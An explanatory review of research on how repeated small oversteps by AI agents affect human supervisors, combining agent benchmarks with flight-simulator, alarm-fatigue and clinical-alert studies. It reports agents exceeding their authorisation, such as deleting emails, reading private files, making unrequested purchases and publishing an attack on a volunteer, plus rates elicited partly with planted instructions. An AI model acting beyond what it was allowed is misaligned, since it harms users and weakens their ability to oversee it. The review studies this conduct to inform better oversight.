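# How repeated minor overreach by AI agents affects the people who supervise them

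## What agent overreach is and how the quality of supervision is measured

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks on a person's behalf. It can read and send email, edit files, run code and buy things, and it chooses the steps as it goes. Agents often do slightly more than the person asked, such as editing an extra file, opening a private message or adding an item to an order. Most of these oversteps do little harm. Often only the person who delegated the task can catch them.

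Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, describe a user called Emily who asks an agent to look through a work inbox and suggest which messages to archive or delete. The agent returns a list, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Emily checks at once and finds that the archived threads were unimportant and the deleted emails were promotions. An agent might overstep on this scale every few days, cancelling a newsletter, then declining a meeting, then tidying a folder nobody mentioned. No single overstep matters much, but the series may change how Emily supervises the agent. She may check more closely, tire of checking, or stop. She will bring whatever habits she forms to the rare overstep that is serious.

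### What counts as overreach

Overreach is an action by an agent that goes beyond what its user asked for or authorised, regardless of the outcome. Zhang and colleagues take this idea from the law of agency, where staying within the assigned scope is the most basic duty of anyone who acts for someone else. Overreach is minor when the harm is small or easy to undo.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition of overreach for coding agents. An action is "overeager" if the user's request does not explicitly or implicitly authorise it and it changes something (a file, a running process, a network connection) or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive, such as the folder that holds login keys. Reading an ordinary file does not count, and neither does a plan that the agent never carries out. Someone who asks for a bug fix rarely lists the files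 the agent may touch, so reasonable people will sometimes disagree about what the request implicitly authorises.

Overreach differs from plain error, such as trying to fix a bug and failing. An agent overreaches if it fixes the bug but also rewrites the configuration. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) made a similar distinction in *Babysitting AI Agents*, where they sorted complaints about agents on Reddit and left out cases where the agent could not do the job. Of the remaining 6,623 failures, 7.5% were actions outside the scope of the task, and another 4.2% were consequential steps taken without asking. An agent can also overreach and fail at the same task. When Zhang and colleagues asked one agent to find a quarterly target figure in its workspace, it searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file there and ran out of steps before finishing.

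Overreach also does not require an attacker. In a prompt injection, an outsider causes the unwanted action by planting text that the agent mistakes for instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, adapted an existing test of such attacks by removing the attacker, so that the simulated agent itself starts the extra actions. Zhang and colleagues built 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure on the agent. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under everyday pressure, compared with 17.6% under a planted instruction.

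Overreach is also distinct from serious harm, although published incidents make the two look alike. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, coded 695 documented incidents and found 261 in which the system reached further or did more than the user had asked. These ranged from OpenAI's Operator agent buying a dozen eggs for about $31, when a journalist had only asked it to find cheap ones, to a coding agent publishing an attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution. Wang and colleagues kept only incidents with an actual failure or harm, so their collection is a poor guide to harmless oversteps, which are not rare. In 91 further pairs from Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where the overstep would do direct harm and 20.8% where it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

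### How often agents overstep

On three benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), agents overreached in roughly 10% to 20% of runs. The benchmarks use different counting methods, and none is based on a sample of everyday use.

Overeager-Bench, the benchmark in *Overeager Coding Agents*, has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four coding agents. In a typical scenario, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder with five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one is the only copy of a set of production passwords. Each scenario has "traps", rules that each detect a particular out-of-scope action, such as deleting the password file. The test software logs every command and file operation and compares the folder before and after the run. A run counts as overeager if it triggers at least one trap, so a run with five oversteps counts the same as a run with one. The mean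 rate was 10.8%. That is probably somewhat high, because when a person re-marked 50 of the runs, they found no oversteps that the rules had missed, but about a quarter of the flagged runs contained no overstep.

In the best-known result from this work, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, overstepped in 0.0% of runs when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when only that passage was removed. These figures come from 76 hand-picked pairs of scenarios rather than the main 500, with Claude Code running on a Chinese model called GLM-4.6. When Qu and colleagues also randomly varied other features, such as the style of the prompt and the clutter in the folder, the gap shrank to 2.6 percentage points. An explicit boundary helps, but how much depends heavily on the task.

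In *SNARE*, a broader follow-up study, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four coding agents on five models, 500 times for each combination, and recorded overreach in 19.51% of the 10,000 runs. A run counts as overreach if a trap fires or if the agent adds or deletes any file that the task did not call for, even if the user would have been happy with the change. The software adds phrases or files that nudge the agent towards overstepping, and it spends part of its budget on the kinds of scenario that have worked best at eliciting overreach so far. Qu and colleagues therefore call the result an elicitation rate. It measures how often they could bring about overreach, which is more often than an ordinary user would see it.

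OpenHands, an open-source agent tested in both benchmarks, shows how much the method matters. Running on Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 model, it overstepped in 1.1% of runs in Overeager-Bench and 42.8% in SNARE. It was the most restrained of the four agents in Overeager-Bench and the least restrained in SNARE. Differences in set-up explain some of this, but neither rate can be taken as a property of the agent.

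The models in both are now old, but Zhang and colleagues tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, on 286 tasks that went well beyond coding. They found overreach in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The overall rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) and high (19.1%). They based their tasks on 44 real cases in which agents had overstepped, and some tasks include a planted instruction, so this rate too is likely to be higher than in everyday use.

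Developers' own tests show that models are improving unevenly. OpenAI reports that on difficult or impossible tasks GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala) reports that OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026, partly because it was worse than its predecessor at staying within authorised tasks. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within scope and being lazy when a task runs into difficulty. If that is right, agents that get things done will sometimes overreach, and users will keep encountering it.

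People who supervise agents will encounter overreach repeatedly even when the rate per task is low. If someone delegates ten tasks a day and one task in ten involves an overstep, the chance of at least one overstep that day is about 65%, assuming the tasks are independent. At one in five, the chance is nearly 90%.

### Three things that could happen to the supervisor

Supervision quality is how well a person stops the actions that should be stopped while letting the others through. Describing it requires both the catch rate, which is the share of unwanted actions that the supervisor stops or corrects, and the false refusal rate, which is the share of legitimate actions that the supervisor blocks. Time spent and the agent's settings provide further information. The most important settings are permission prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it, and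 auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking each time.

Repeated minor overreach could make a supervisor more vigilant by serving as a warning that does little harm. In a survey of 73 experienced users by Mittal and colleagues, one participant threw away an agent's out-of-scope changes and redid the fix by hand. The participant had previously relied on the agent's own summary, but from then on read every change before accepting it. The participant rated the episode only "slightly serious".

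Or checking could wear the supervisor out. Each inspection takes attention, and if the last ten oversteps were harmless, the supervisor may expect little from inspecting the eleventh. They would still look at each action, but more briefly, and approve more of them from habit.

The last candidate is giving up, which means no longer checking or correcting the agent at all. A person may switch the agent off and do the work alone, or turn on auto-approval and accept the results. In both cases, the person has stopped judging individual actions.

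| Effect | Catch rate | False refusals | Time spent | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More vigilance | Rises | Rise, unless judgement also improves | Rises | Narrower permissions, more prompts |
| Exhaustion | Falls as the work goes on | Usually fall, as approval becomes a habit | Falls per action | Little change at first |
| Giving up, agent left on | Near zero | Near zero | Near zero | Auto-approval |
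| Giving up, agent switched off | No actions left to catch | All the agent's useful work is lost | Moves to doing the task by hand | Agent disabled |

The same survey offers weak evidence that people get used to failures rather than becoming more alarmed by them. Participants who had experienced a given kind of failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than those who merely thought it plausible, and were more willing to delegate again. But Mittal and colleagues recruited people who use agents often, so the survey could hardly have detected people who had stopped using agents because of failures.

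Four more terms come from research on older kinds of automation. Compliance is acting when a machine raises an alarm, and reliance is staying at ease when the machine is silent. Complacency is checking a machine too little because it usually works. Disuse is ignoring or switching off a machine that would have helped. An agent's permission prompt is equivalent to an alarm. If an agent oversteps without asking, its user has reason to trust its silence less, which should reduce reliance. Asking about trivial things should reduce compliance, because the user has reason to approve prompts without considering them. Reddit users complain about both faults, and fixing one can easily make the other worse.

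### Telling better judgement from greater suspicion

A supervisor's catch rate may rise because supervision has improved or only because the supervisor refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two possibilities.

The theory treats each action as leaving the supervisor with some impression of how suspicious it is. Legitimate actions vary around a low average and unwanted ones around a higher average, and the two ranges overlap. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages in standard deviations. It measures how well the person can tell unwanted actions from legitimate ones. The criterion is how much suspicion the person needs before refusing. Sensitivity follows from the two rates:

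d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, higher percentages become positive numbers and lower ones negative.

Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, of which 20 are unwanted. At first the supervisor catches 60% of the unwanted actions and refuses 10% of the legitimate ones, or 12 catches and 8 false refusals. After weeks of small oversteps the figures are 80% and 25%, or 16 catches and 20 false refusals. The supervisor has become more vigilant in the sense of refusing more actions, but is no better at telling good actions from bad. That ability, measured by d′, was 0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53 before and is 0.84 + 0.67 = 1.51 now. Only the criterion has moved, from 1.28 standard deviations above the average legitimate action to 0.67. If the catch rate had risen to 80% while false refusals stayed at 10%,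 d′ would have been 2.12, a real gain in judgement.

Conversely, a supervisor who catches only 30% of unwanted actions and refuses 2% of legitimate ones looks careless, but d′ is again about 1.5. This person could probably return to the earlier catch rate by refusing more readily. That would not work for someone whose d′ had dropped through fatigue, because it would mostly block good work. A high approval rate for permission prompts therefore does not show, on its own, whether people have tired, have relaxed their criterion or have a well-behaved agent.

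A lower criterion can be the right choice, depending on what the extra catches prevent. In the example, it produces four extra catches and twelve extra false refusals. That many false refusals is too high if each catch saves a promotional email, but easily justified if each saves the only copy of the production passwords. Problems arise when supervisors judge high-stakes cases by a criterion they formed over months of low-stakes ones.

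The simple formula for d′ assumes that a supervisor's impressions of wanted and unwanted actions follow normal curves with the same spread. It also requires knowing which actions were in fact unwanted. An experimenter knows this, but a company looking at its usage logs mostly does not. And d′ has no finite value when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, so it can't be calculated for a person who has turned on auto-approval and catches nothing and refuses nothing. Giving up on supervision therefore shows in a person's settings and the hours they spend supervising, rather than in d′.

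### How close the existing evidence comes

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of minor oversteps and then measured how well people supervised afterwards. The benchmarks cannot measure this effect because they test agents without human supervisors. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, even the "user" whom the agent may consult is another language model with a nearly fixed script, so the tests cannot show whether a person would tire of answering.

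The available evidence comes from cases that each share something with the missing experiment. Yan's study covers a similar subject, since people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant that overstepped seven times in 18 actions. But everyone saw the same seven oversteps, so the study cannot show how the effect of a seventh differs from that of a first. Flight-simulator experiments are closer in method because they varied a machine's reliability and measured how well people watched it, but those machines failed at their assigned job rather than going beyond it. Alarm research deals with long runs of harmless interruptions. A car that brakes for no reason is closer to overreach because it acts when nobody asked it to. Records of permission prompts and of developers' daily practice involve real agents and real work, but nobody assigned those users to an agent that oversteps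 often or one that rarely does, and frustrated users may already have left.

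## Flight-simulator experiments on watching unreliable machines

The best support for the idea that small failures keep people alert comes from aviation psychology. By the early 1990s, pilots spent much of each flight watching automated systems, and NASA's incident reporting scheme already had a category for complacency. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, set out to show in a laboratory that complacency makes people miss a machine's failures. They varied how reliable the machine was and whether its reliability stayed constant.

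### The experiment

Forty people took part in two experiments, each working through four 30-minute sessions of a desktop flight simulation. An earlier report, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describes the main experiment, which had 24 participants, in detail. Participants manually kept a drifting target in the centre of a window with a joystick and held the fuel in two tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off. Meanwhile, the computer monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. When a pointer went out of range, the computer normally lit a red warning light and corrected the fault in four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on, so the participant had to notice the pointer and press a key.

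Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For the first 100 minutes, the computer's reliability stayed constant for half of the participants, at either a high or a low level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for the other half.

| Computer's reliability | Faults it missed per block | Faults it missed in 100 minutes | Share of these that people caught |
|---|---|---|---|
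| Constant, high (87.5%) | 2 | 20 | Low throughout |
| Constant, low (56.25%) | 7 | 70 | Low throughout |
| Variable | 2 and 7 in turn | 45 | Above 80% after the fourth block |

The constant and variable groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block, and the gap widened. According to the 1993 paper, the constant group became substantially worse at about 20 minutes.

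For the last 20 minutes, the researchers turned off the automatic monitoring without warning, so people had to detect all sixteen faults in each block themselves. This corresponds to the rare serious overstep by an AI agent. The constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group. The habits people formed while the machine mostly worked still affected them after it stopped working.

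The 1992 report gives catch rates but no count of needless key presses, so d′ cannot be calculated from it. The variable group may have been better at telling a faulty gauge from a healthy one, or simply more ready to suspect a fault. The extra catches seem to have had little downside, since both groups had the same reaction times and performed equally well on the joystick and fuel tasks.

### Change mattered more than the number of failures

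The table shows that the number of failures does not explain why the variable group watched more closely. People in the constant, low-reliability group had 70 faults to find that the computer had missed, against 45 for the variable group, and still found a much smaller share. They also did no better than people whose computer missed only 20, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. Each constant subgroup had only about six of the 24 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the two subgroups. Still, these results give no sign that frequent failures alone keep people alert.

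Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment". A person forms a view of a device on first encountering it, and each similar encounter hardens that view. Someone whose computer misses seven faults in every block soon stops revising their view of it, but they can't settle on one if the computer is good for ten minutes and poor for the next ten.

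If the same holds for AI agents, users could end up watching an agent that steadily oversteps in one task out of ten about as little as they would watch a nearly faultless one. They would pay more attention to an agent whose behaviour changed from week to week, but that is not a good reason to make a product unreliable. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tried another way to keep people attentive. They shifted tasks between the person and the machine, either according to a model or in response to how well the person was performing. Both methods improved people's monitoring of the automation.

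### Why other tasks matter

When watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the computer's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or variable. So steady reliability makes people poor monitors when they have something else to do, but not by itself.

The usual explanation is that a person with three tasks can look closely at only one at a time, and looks most often where they expect to find something that needs action. The joystick task needs constant correction, while the gauges need action only when the computer has missed something. As the person comes to expect few misses, they check the gauges less often and spend the time on the other tasks. The instructions in the 1992 experiment also encouraged this. The researchers told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel because the computer was handling the gauges, but also told them that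 the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to supervise it. People who delegate work to an agent are in much the same position, since they delegate in order to do something else.

The set-up probably reinforced the effect. If neither the computer nor the person detected a fault, the fault corrected itself ten seconds after it began. People therefore saw only the failures they caught, so anyone who rarely checked would have thought the computer more reliable than it was. An agent's unnoticed oversteps could mislead its user in the same way.

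The variable group caught far more faults than the constant group and did just as well on the other two tasks, so the constant group does not appear to have gained anything from its inattention. This partly answers the fair objection that missing a fault does not prove someone checked too little. With two other tasks to do, it may be sensible to look at the gauges only now and then.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the later studies and explained their findings mainly in terms of attention. They concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated task for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or the absence of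 an alert, instead of checking for oneself, and that working in a team does not remove it. Telling users to review an agent's work carefully is therefore unlikely to achieve much while they have other work to do.

Later research casts doubt on two related claims. The first is that people's minds wander more when a machine is reliable. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested this with 16 volunteers at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and found that mind wandering did not depend on the machine's reliability. The sample was small, and a person can neglect a gauge while concentrating hard on a joystick, so the result does not rule out the explanation that people pay less attention to a reliable machine. The second claim comes from Griffiths and colleagues, who found that people whose trust in a highly automated system had risen were slower to take over when it failed, by almost ten seconds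 per point of trust. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports a replication attempt that found no effect of trust, although people who were more engaged in the task responded faster. Users' reported trust in an agent may therefore be a poor guide to how well they will step in.

People also differ in how well they monitor automation. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes an experiment in which 40 students filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to automation and then did a similar set of tasks. Those who scored high on "complacency potential" were worse at both monitoring and the joystick task.

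### What a first failure teaches

Everyone in the flight simulator saw failures from the start. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, a research group in Berlin, compared people who had seen a machine fail with people who had only been told that it might. The group trained engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm and named the cause. All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it, but only half saw it miss two out of ten faults during training.

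In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18.2% of those who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The second group had also checked the system more during quiet periods, making 19 requests for information a minute against the first group's 14. Three faults later, the aid missed another, and the groups' rates were almost level, at 22.2% for the first and 18.2% for the second. One real failure had taught the first group about as much as the training had taught the second. The experiment had only 23 usable participants, but the initial gap is large.

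However, the students became more careful only about the kind of failure they had seen. When the aid raised an alarm but named the wrong cause, 74% of them accepted the diagnosis and ordered the wrong repair, and those who had seen it miss faults were no more careful than the rest. Bahner and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by their group, students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not watch the system more closely while the aid was silent. The group sees this as good calibration, since people learn which part of a machine is unreliable. It is less reassuring when an agent has access to many kinds of accounts and files. A user who has caught the agent editing an extra file may start to read every file change, as one participant surveyed by Mittal and colleagues did, and still give no thought to what it does with email.

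*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) examined how long the effect of one failure lasts. In the study, 88 students operated the same spacecraft with an aid that proposed a diagnosis and carried out the whole repair if the student confirmed it, much like a permission prompt. For half of the students, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid was then right either 5 or 20 times in a row before giving a final wrong diagnosis. Of the students who had experienced the early failure, 4.5% accepted this last diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of the others.

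Trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but checking did not fall back as trust recovered. Over the two hours of the longer version, students who had seen the early failure looked at 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify a diagnosis, and the others looked at 92.0%. So a single early failure can create a habit of checking that lasts after trust recovers, at least over two hours. The habit may have faded somewhat, since none of the 22 students accepted the final, wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones and 2 of 22 did after 20, but those numbers are too small to show a trend.

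Of the eleven students who accepted the final wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that contradicted it, but four of those five could not correctly recall afterwards what they had seen. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". So a user may not have taken in an agent's changes even if the log records that they opened each one.

Together, these experiments suggest that the first failure has most of the effect on people's behaviour. Going from no failures to one or two changed behaviour a great deal, while going from 20 to 70 at a steady rate made no detectable difference. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and kinds of participant differed, but it is evidence against the idea that each further overstep by an agent makes its user more vigilant.

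### From missed faults to unwanted actions

The flight simulator's computer sometimes failed to report a problem but never raised a false alarm. An agent's overstep often leaves a trace, such as a changed file or a sent message, which could make it easier to catch than a pointer that is out of range for ten seconds. But the supervisor may catch it too late to prevent harm, and it is often harder to tell whether an action was an overstep than whether a gauge is out of range.

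The Berlin experiments narrow this gap a little, because their aids recommended actions and sometimes carried them out. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared an aid that only named the fault, one that also listed the repair steps, and one that performed the repair after the student confirmed it. Students relied too heavily on all three, and how much the aid did made no clear difference. So people probably also under-check machines that do more than watch. But even the most active aid acted only after the student confirmed the repair, and none of the aids did anything extra that nobody had asked for.

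A harder problem is that the simulator had no failures that could safely be ignored. Participants were there to catch every fault the automation missed, and catching it was always right. With an agent, most oversteps are harmless, and the user may learn from them that oversteps in general can be ignored. These experiments cannot show whether that lesson would cancel out the alertness. The closest they come to trivial lapses is a companion experiment in the 1992 report, where the computer took over one of the three tasks completely for ten minutes at a time and was occasionally a little slow or inaccurate. Parasuraman and colleagues asked participants to note these lapses and report them afterwards. Participants reported 50% of them on the joystick task, 40% on the gauges and 25% on the fuel task. They may have noticed others and forgotten them, but people do not reliably notice small deviations.

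The experiments were also short, with about two hours on the task. The variable group's advantage was still growing during that time, and nobody showed signs of wearing out. Two hours is long enough for complacency to appear, but it provides little evidence about whether someone who has been catching an agent's small oversteps for months will keep catching them.

Finally, participants in the simulator could not switch the machine off, so the experiment could not show whether they would give up on it. Victor Riley ran experiments in which people could choose whether to use the automation. As Gawron describes them, students had to sort characters into letters and numbers while keeping a marker on target, and could hand the sorting to a computer that was right either 50% or 90% of the time. Only 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high, but the share did not fall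 after the computer had failed. When Riley repeated the test with pilots, a third of them kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

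## False and repeated alarms in control rooms and clinics

After enough false alarms, people may respond late or not at all, which researchers call the "cry-wolf" effect. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a mentally demanding hand-control task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to a share of the alarms roughly equal to the share that were true. The rest responded to all of them or none.

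### What it costs to answer in proportion

Psychologists call the majority's approach probability matching. In *Probability Matching on a Simple Simulated Foraging Task*, Ellerby and Tunney describe it as the extreme case of a general tendency to spread choices across options, even when that lowers the total reward. When a quarter of alarms are true, someone who cannot tell true from false and answers a quarter of all alarms catches only a quarter of the true ones, though this may feel like a sensible compromise.

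The loss is largest when true alarms are rare and important. Suppose 100 alarms sound and five are true. Each alarm takes a minute to answer, and each true alarm left unanswered leads to ten hours of repairs.

| Strategy | Alarms answered | True alarms missed, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all | 100 | 0 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| Match | 5 | 4.75 | 47 hours 35 minutes |
| Ignore all | 0 | 5 | 50 hours |

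Matching is hardly better here than ignoring every alarm. Its expected total time is always a weighted average of the other two strategies' times, so one of them is always at least as good. Which one depends on how much work a missed alarm causes. If each missed alarm caused only ten minutes of work, ignoring all 100 would take the least time, at 50 minutes.

Bliss and colleagues used only alarms that were true at least 25% of the time, but the Berlin group behind the life-support experiments went as low as 10%. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, put 56 students in the simulated control room of a chemical plant. The students did arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked containers of the finished product. When an alarm sounded, they could send the container for rework or let it pass, but they could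 not check beforehand which was right.

Students whose alarms were true 10% of the time answered about 16% of them in the second half of the experiment. That average is close to matching, which means answering alarms at the rate they are true, but individual strategies varied widely. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true at most half the time, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly all. Even the students with mixed strategies mostly answered more often than matching would predict.

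Ignoring the alarms was a reasonable choice in this experiment. Students lost two points for either missing a faulty container or reworking a good one, so a student whose alarms were mostly false scored best by ignoring them all. This also left more time for the arithmetic, and students with less accurate alarms did complete more orders. People who ignore alarms are therefore not always being inattentive. Ignoring alarms becomes dangerous when missing a real problem does far more harm than an unnecessary check, as in the table.

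All five groups had a detector that caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The groups differed only in how many containers were faulty. With those rates, if about 5% of containers are faulty, one alarm in ten is true. Better detectors also give mostly false alarms if faults are rare enough. If one case in 100 is faulty, a detector that catches 95% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of normal cases will be wrong in about five alarms out of six. Anyone who builds a warning system for rare, serious oversteps by AI agents has the same problem.

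### False alarms and misses do different damage

An alarm can also fail by staying silent when it should sound. Joachim Meyer, whose work separated compliance from reliance, proposed that each kind of failure mainly affects one of them. False alarms should reduce compliance because they make an alert less informative, and misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less informative. There is no obvious reason for either failure to affect the other response. If a smoke detector goes off whenever someone makes toast, its owner can still trust it when it is quiet.

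Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether the two are independent in practice. They had 32 students hold a drifting target in place with a joystick while watching a gauge that took mental arithmetic to read. Eight students had no help with the gauge. The other 24 had an aid that was meant to give a voice alert when the gauge went out of range. For one group of eight, the aid was always right. For the second group, it gave 32 false alarms in 80 trials and missed nothing. For the third, it missed 32 of the 40 real failures and gave no false alarms. The students knew in advance which kind of error to expect.

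| Aid | Response time when the aid correctly raised an alarm | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 seconds (equivalent trials, no alarm) | 3.03 |
| Always right | 0.41 seconds | 3.20 |
| 32 misses | 0.37 seconds | 2.61 |
| 32 false alarms | 1.69 seconds | 2.04 |

Misses did not reduce compliance, as Meyer's theory predicts. When the miss-prone aid did raise an alarm, students responded as fast as those whose aid was perfect. False alarms made students about four times slower, and also slower and less accurate than students with no aid. They still accepted 93% of the true alarms, so they were not ignoring the aid. They probably double-checked each alarm, yet they accepted 35% of the false ones. The lower d′ means they had become worse at telling a failure from a normal reading. Dixon and colleagues found no significant change in the students' criterion, though with groups of eight,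 the study could easily have missed one.

The false alarms also worsened performance in a way the theory does not predict. Students who received them had no reason to look at the gauge while the aid was silent, because it never missed a failure. Yet their joystick error in those periods averaged 243, compared with at most 131 for students with a perfect aid or no aid. They were apparently watching the gauge anyway. One possible reason is that false alarms are easy to notice and annoying, so people conclude that the whole machine is unreliable. Another is that the students checked the gauge in advance to be ready to judge the next alarm.

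This spillover is not well established. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign of it, since students whose alarms were mostly false still trusted the system's green light. They also cite earlier experiments both for and against it. The narrower result, that false alarms weaken the response to later alarms, has much more support. It gives reason to expect that an agent's needless requests for approval weaken the response to necessary ones.

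Students with the miss-prone aid caught about 95% of the failures it missed, whereas people in the flight simulator whose computer missed faults at a steady rate caught few of them. Differences between the set-ups probably explain much of this gap. Dixon and colleagues told students what kind of error to expect and flashed the screen green or red after each trial to show whether their response had been right. An undetected failure also lasted at least 18 seconds, while a fault in the simulator corrected itself after ten. People may well keep watching a machine that often fails if they find out about each failure they overlooked.

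### Alarms that people can check

In the field, false alarms do not always produce neglect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to study 497 alerts at five air traffic control facilities. These alerts warn a controller that two aircraft are about to come too close together, and 47% of them were false. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no slower or less likely to respond to true ones, and that aircraft there did not actually come too close more often. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded.

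One explanation is that too few of the alerts were false. About half were true, and in an earlier laboratory experiment that Manzey and colleagues describe, people responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true and were clearly slower only when 25% were. Alerts in some control rooms are much less reliable. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings for en-route traffic were nuisances. In West African airspace, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts classed 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. Wickens and colleagues' finding may not apply to alerts like these. Their comparison of five facilities could also have missed a moderate effect.

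The other explanation is that controllers can check an alert against the radar picture in front of them. This takes little extra effort because watching the traffic is their main job. In their remaining three experiments, Manzey and colleagues tested how much such a check matters.

In the first of these, 80 students did the chemical plant task again, but could now open a display that always showed whether a container was faulty. Each check took about eight seconds, and the students could not work on their orders during that time. This time, nobody ignored more than 90% of the alarms. Of the 32 students for whom only 10% or 30% of alarms were true, just two ignored more than half. Most of the 32 checked almost every alarm, even though nearly all the checks at the 10% level showed that nothing was wrong.

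This diligence slowed the students down. Among those whose alarms were true at most half the time, students who could check completed about 19% fewer orders than those in the first experiment, who could not. Oddly, students made the right decision on 98% of alarms when only 10% were true, but on 82% when 70% were true, because those with the better alarms more often acted without checking. They were willing to risk reworking a good container but not to risk passing a faulty one, even though the penalties were the same.

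Manzey and colleagues then made checking harder. When each check took about 14 seconds, students checked only slightly less, and three of 60 ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect. With the third task, students ignored most alarms when 10% were true, and three of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90%. When 30% were true, checking was still the most common response. The amount of other work therefore seems to matter more than the length of a single check, which fits the flight-simulator finding that people monitored poorly only when they had something else to do.

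These results suggest that people will put up with many harmless interruptions if each comes with a quick way to see whether it matters. But the students had two advantages that someone supervising an agent lacks. They had practised on 100 cases with feedback and then seen the exact number of true and false alarms, so they did not have to guess how reliable the system was. Checking also always gave them the right answer, whereas a user who looks at a changed file sees what the agent did but may still have to work out whether the request implicitly authorised it.

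### Reminders to doctors

Doctors receive computer alerts for years, whereas laboratory sessions last an hour or two. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) used medical records to test two explanations for why doctors dismiss so many alerts. The overload explanation is that clinicians receive too much information to pick out the part that matters. The desensitisation explanation is that an alert works best when it is new and loses its effect as people get used to it. Overload calls for fewer uninformative alerts, while desensitisation calls for retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

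The records covered 93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York from January 2010 to June 2013. These clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. To test for overload, Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians' acceptance rates with how many patients they saw, how ill the patients were, how many reminders came up per visit and how many of these were repeats. A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The researchers could not judge the usefulness of over a million alerts one by one, so they treated repeats as a rough sign that an alert contained nothing new.

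The median clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 19% of all reminders. After adjusting for other factors, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any one of them. A clinician who averaged two more per visit than a colleague would be about half as likely to accept a given reminder (0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49). Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients and visits made no detectable difference to acceptance, so the volume of work does not explain the dismissals.

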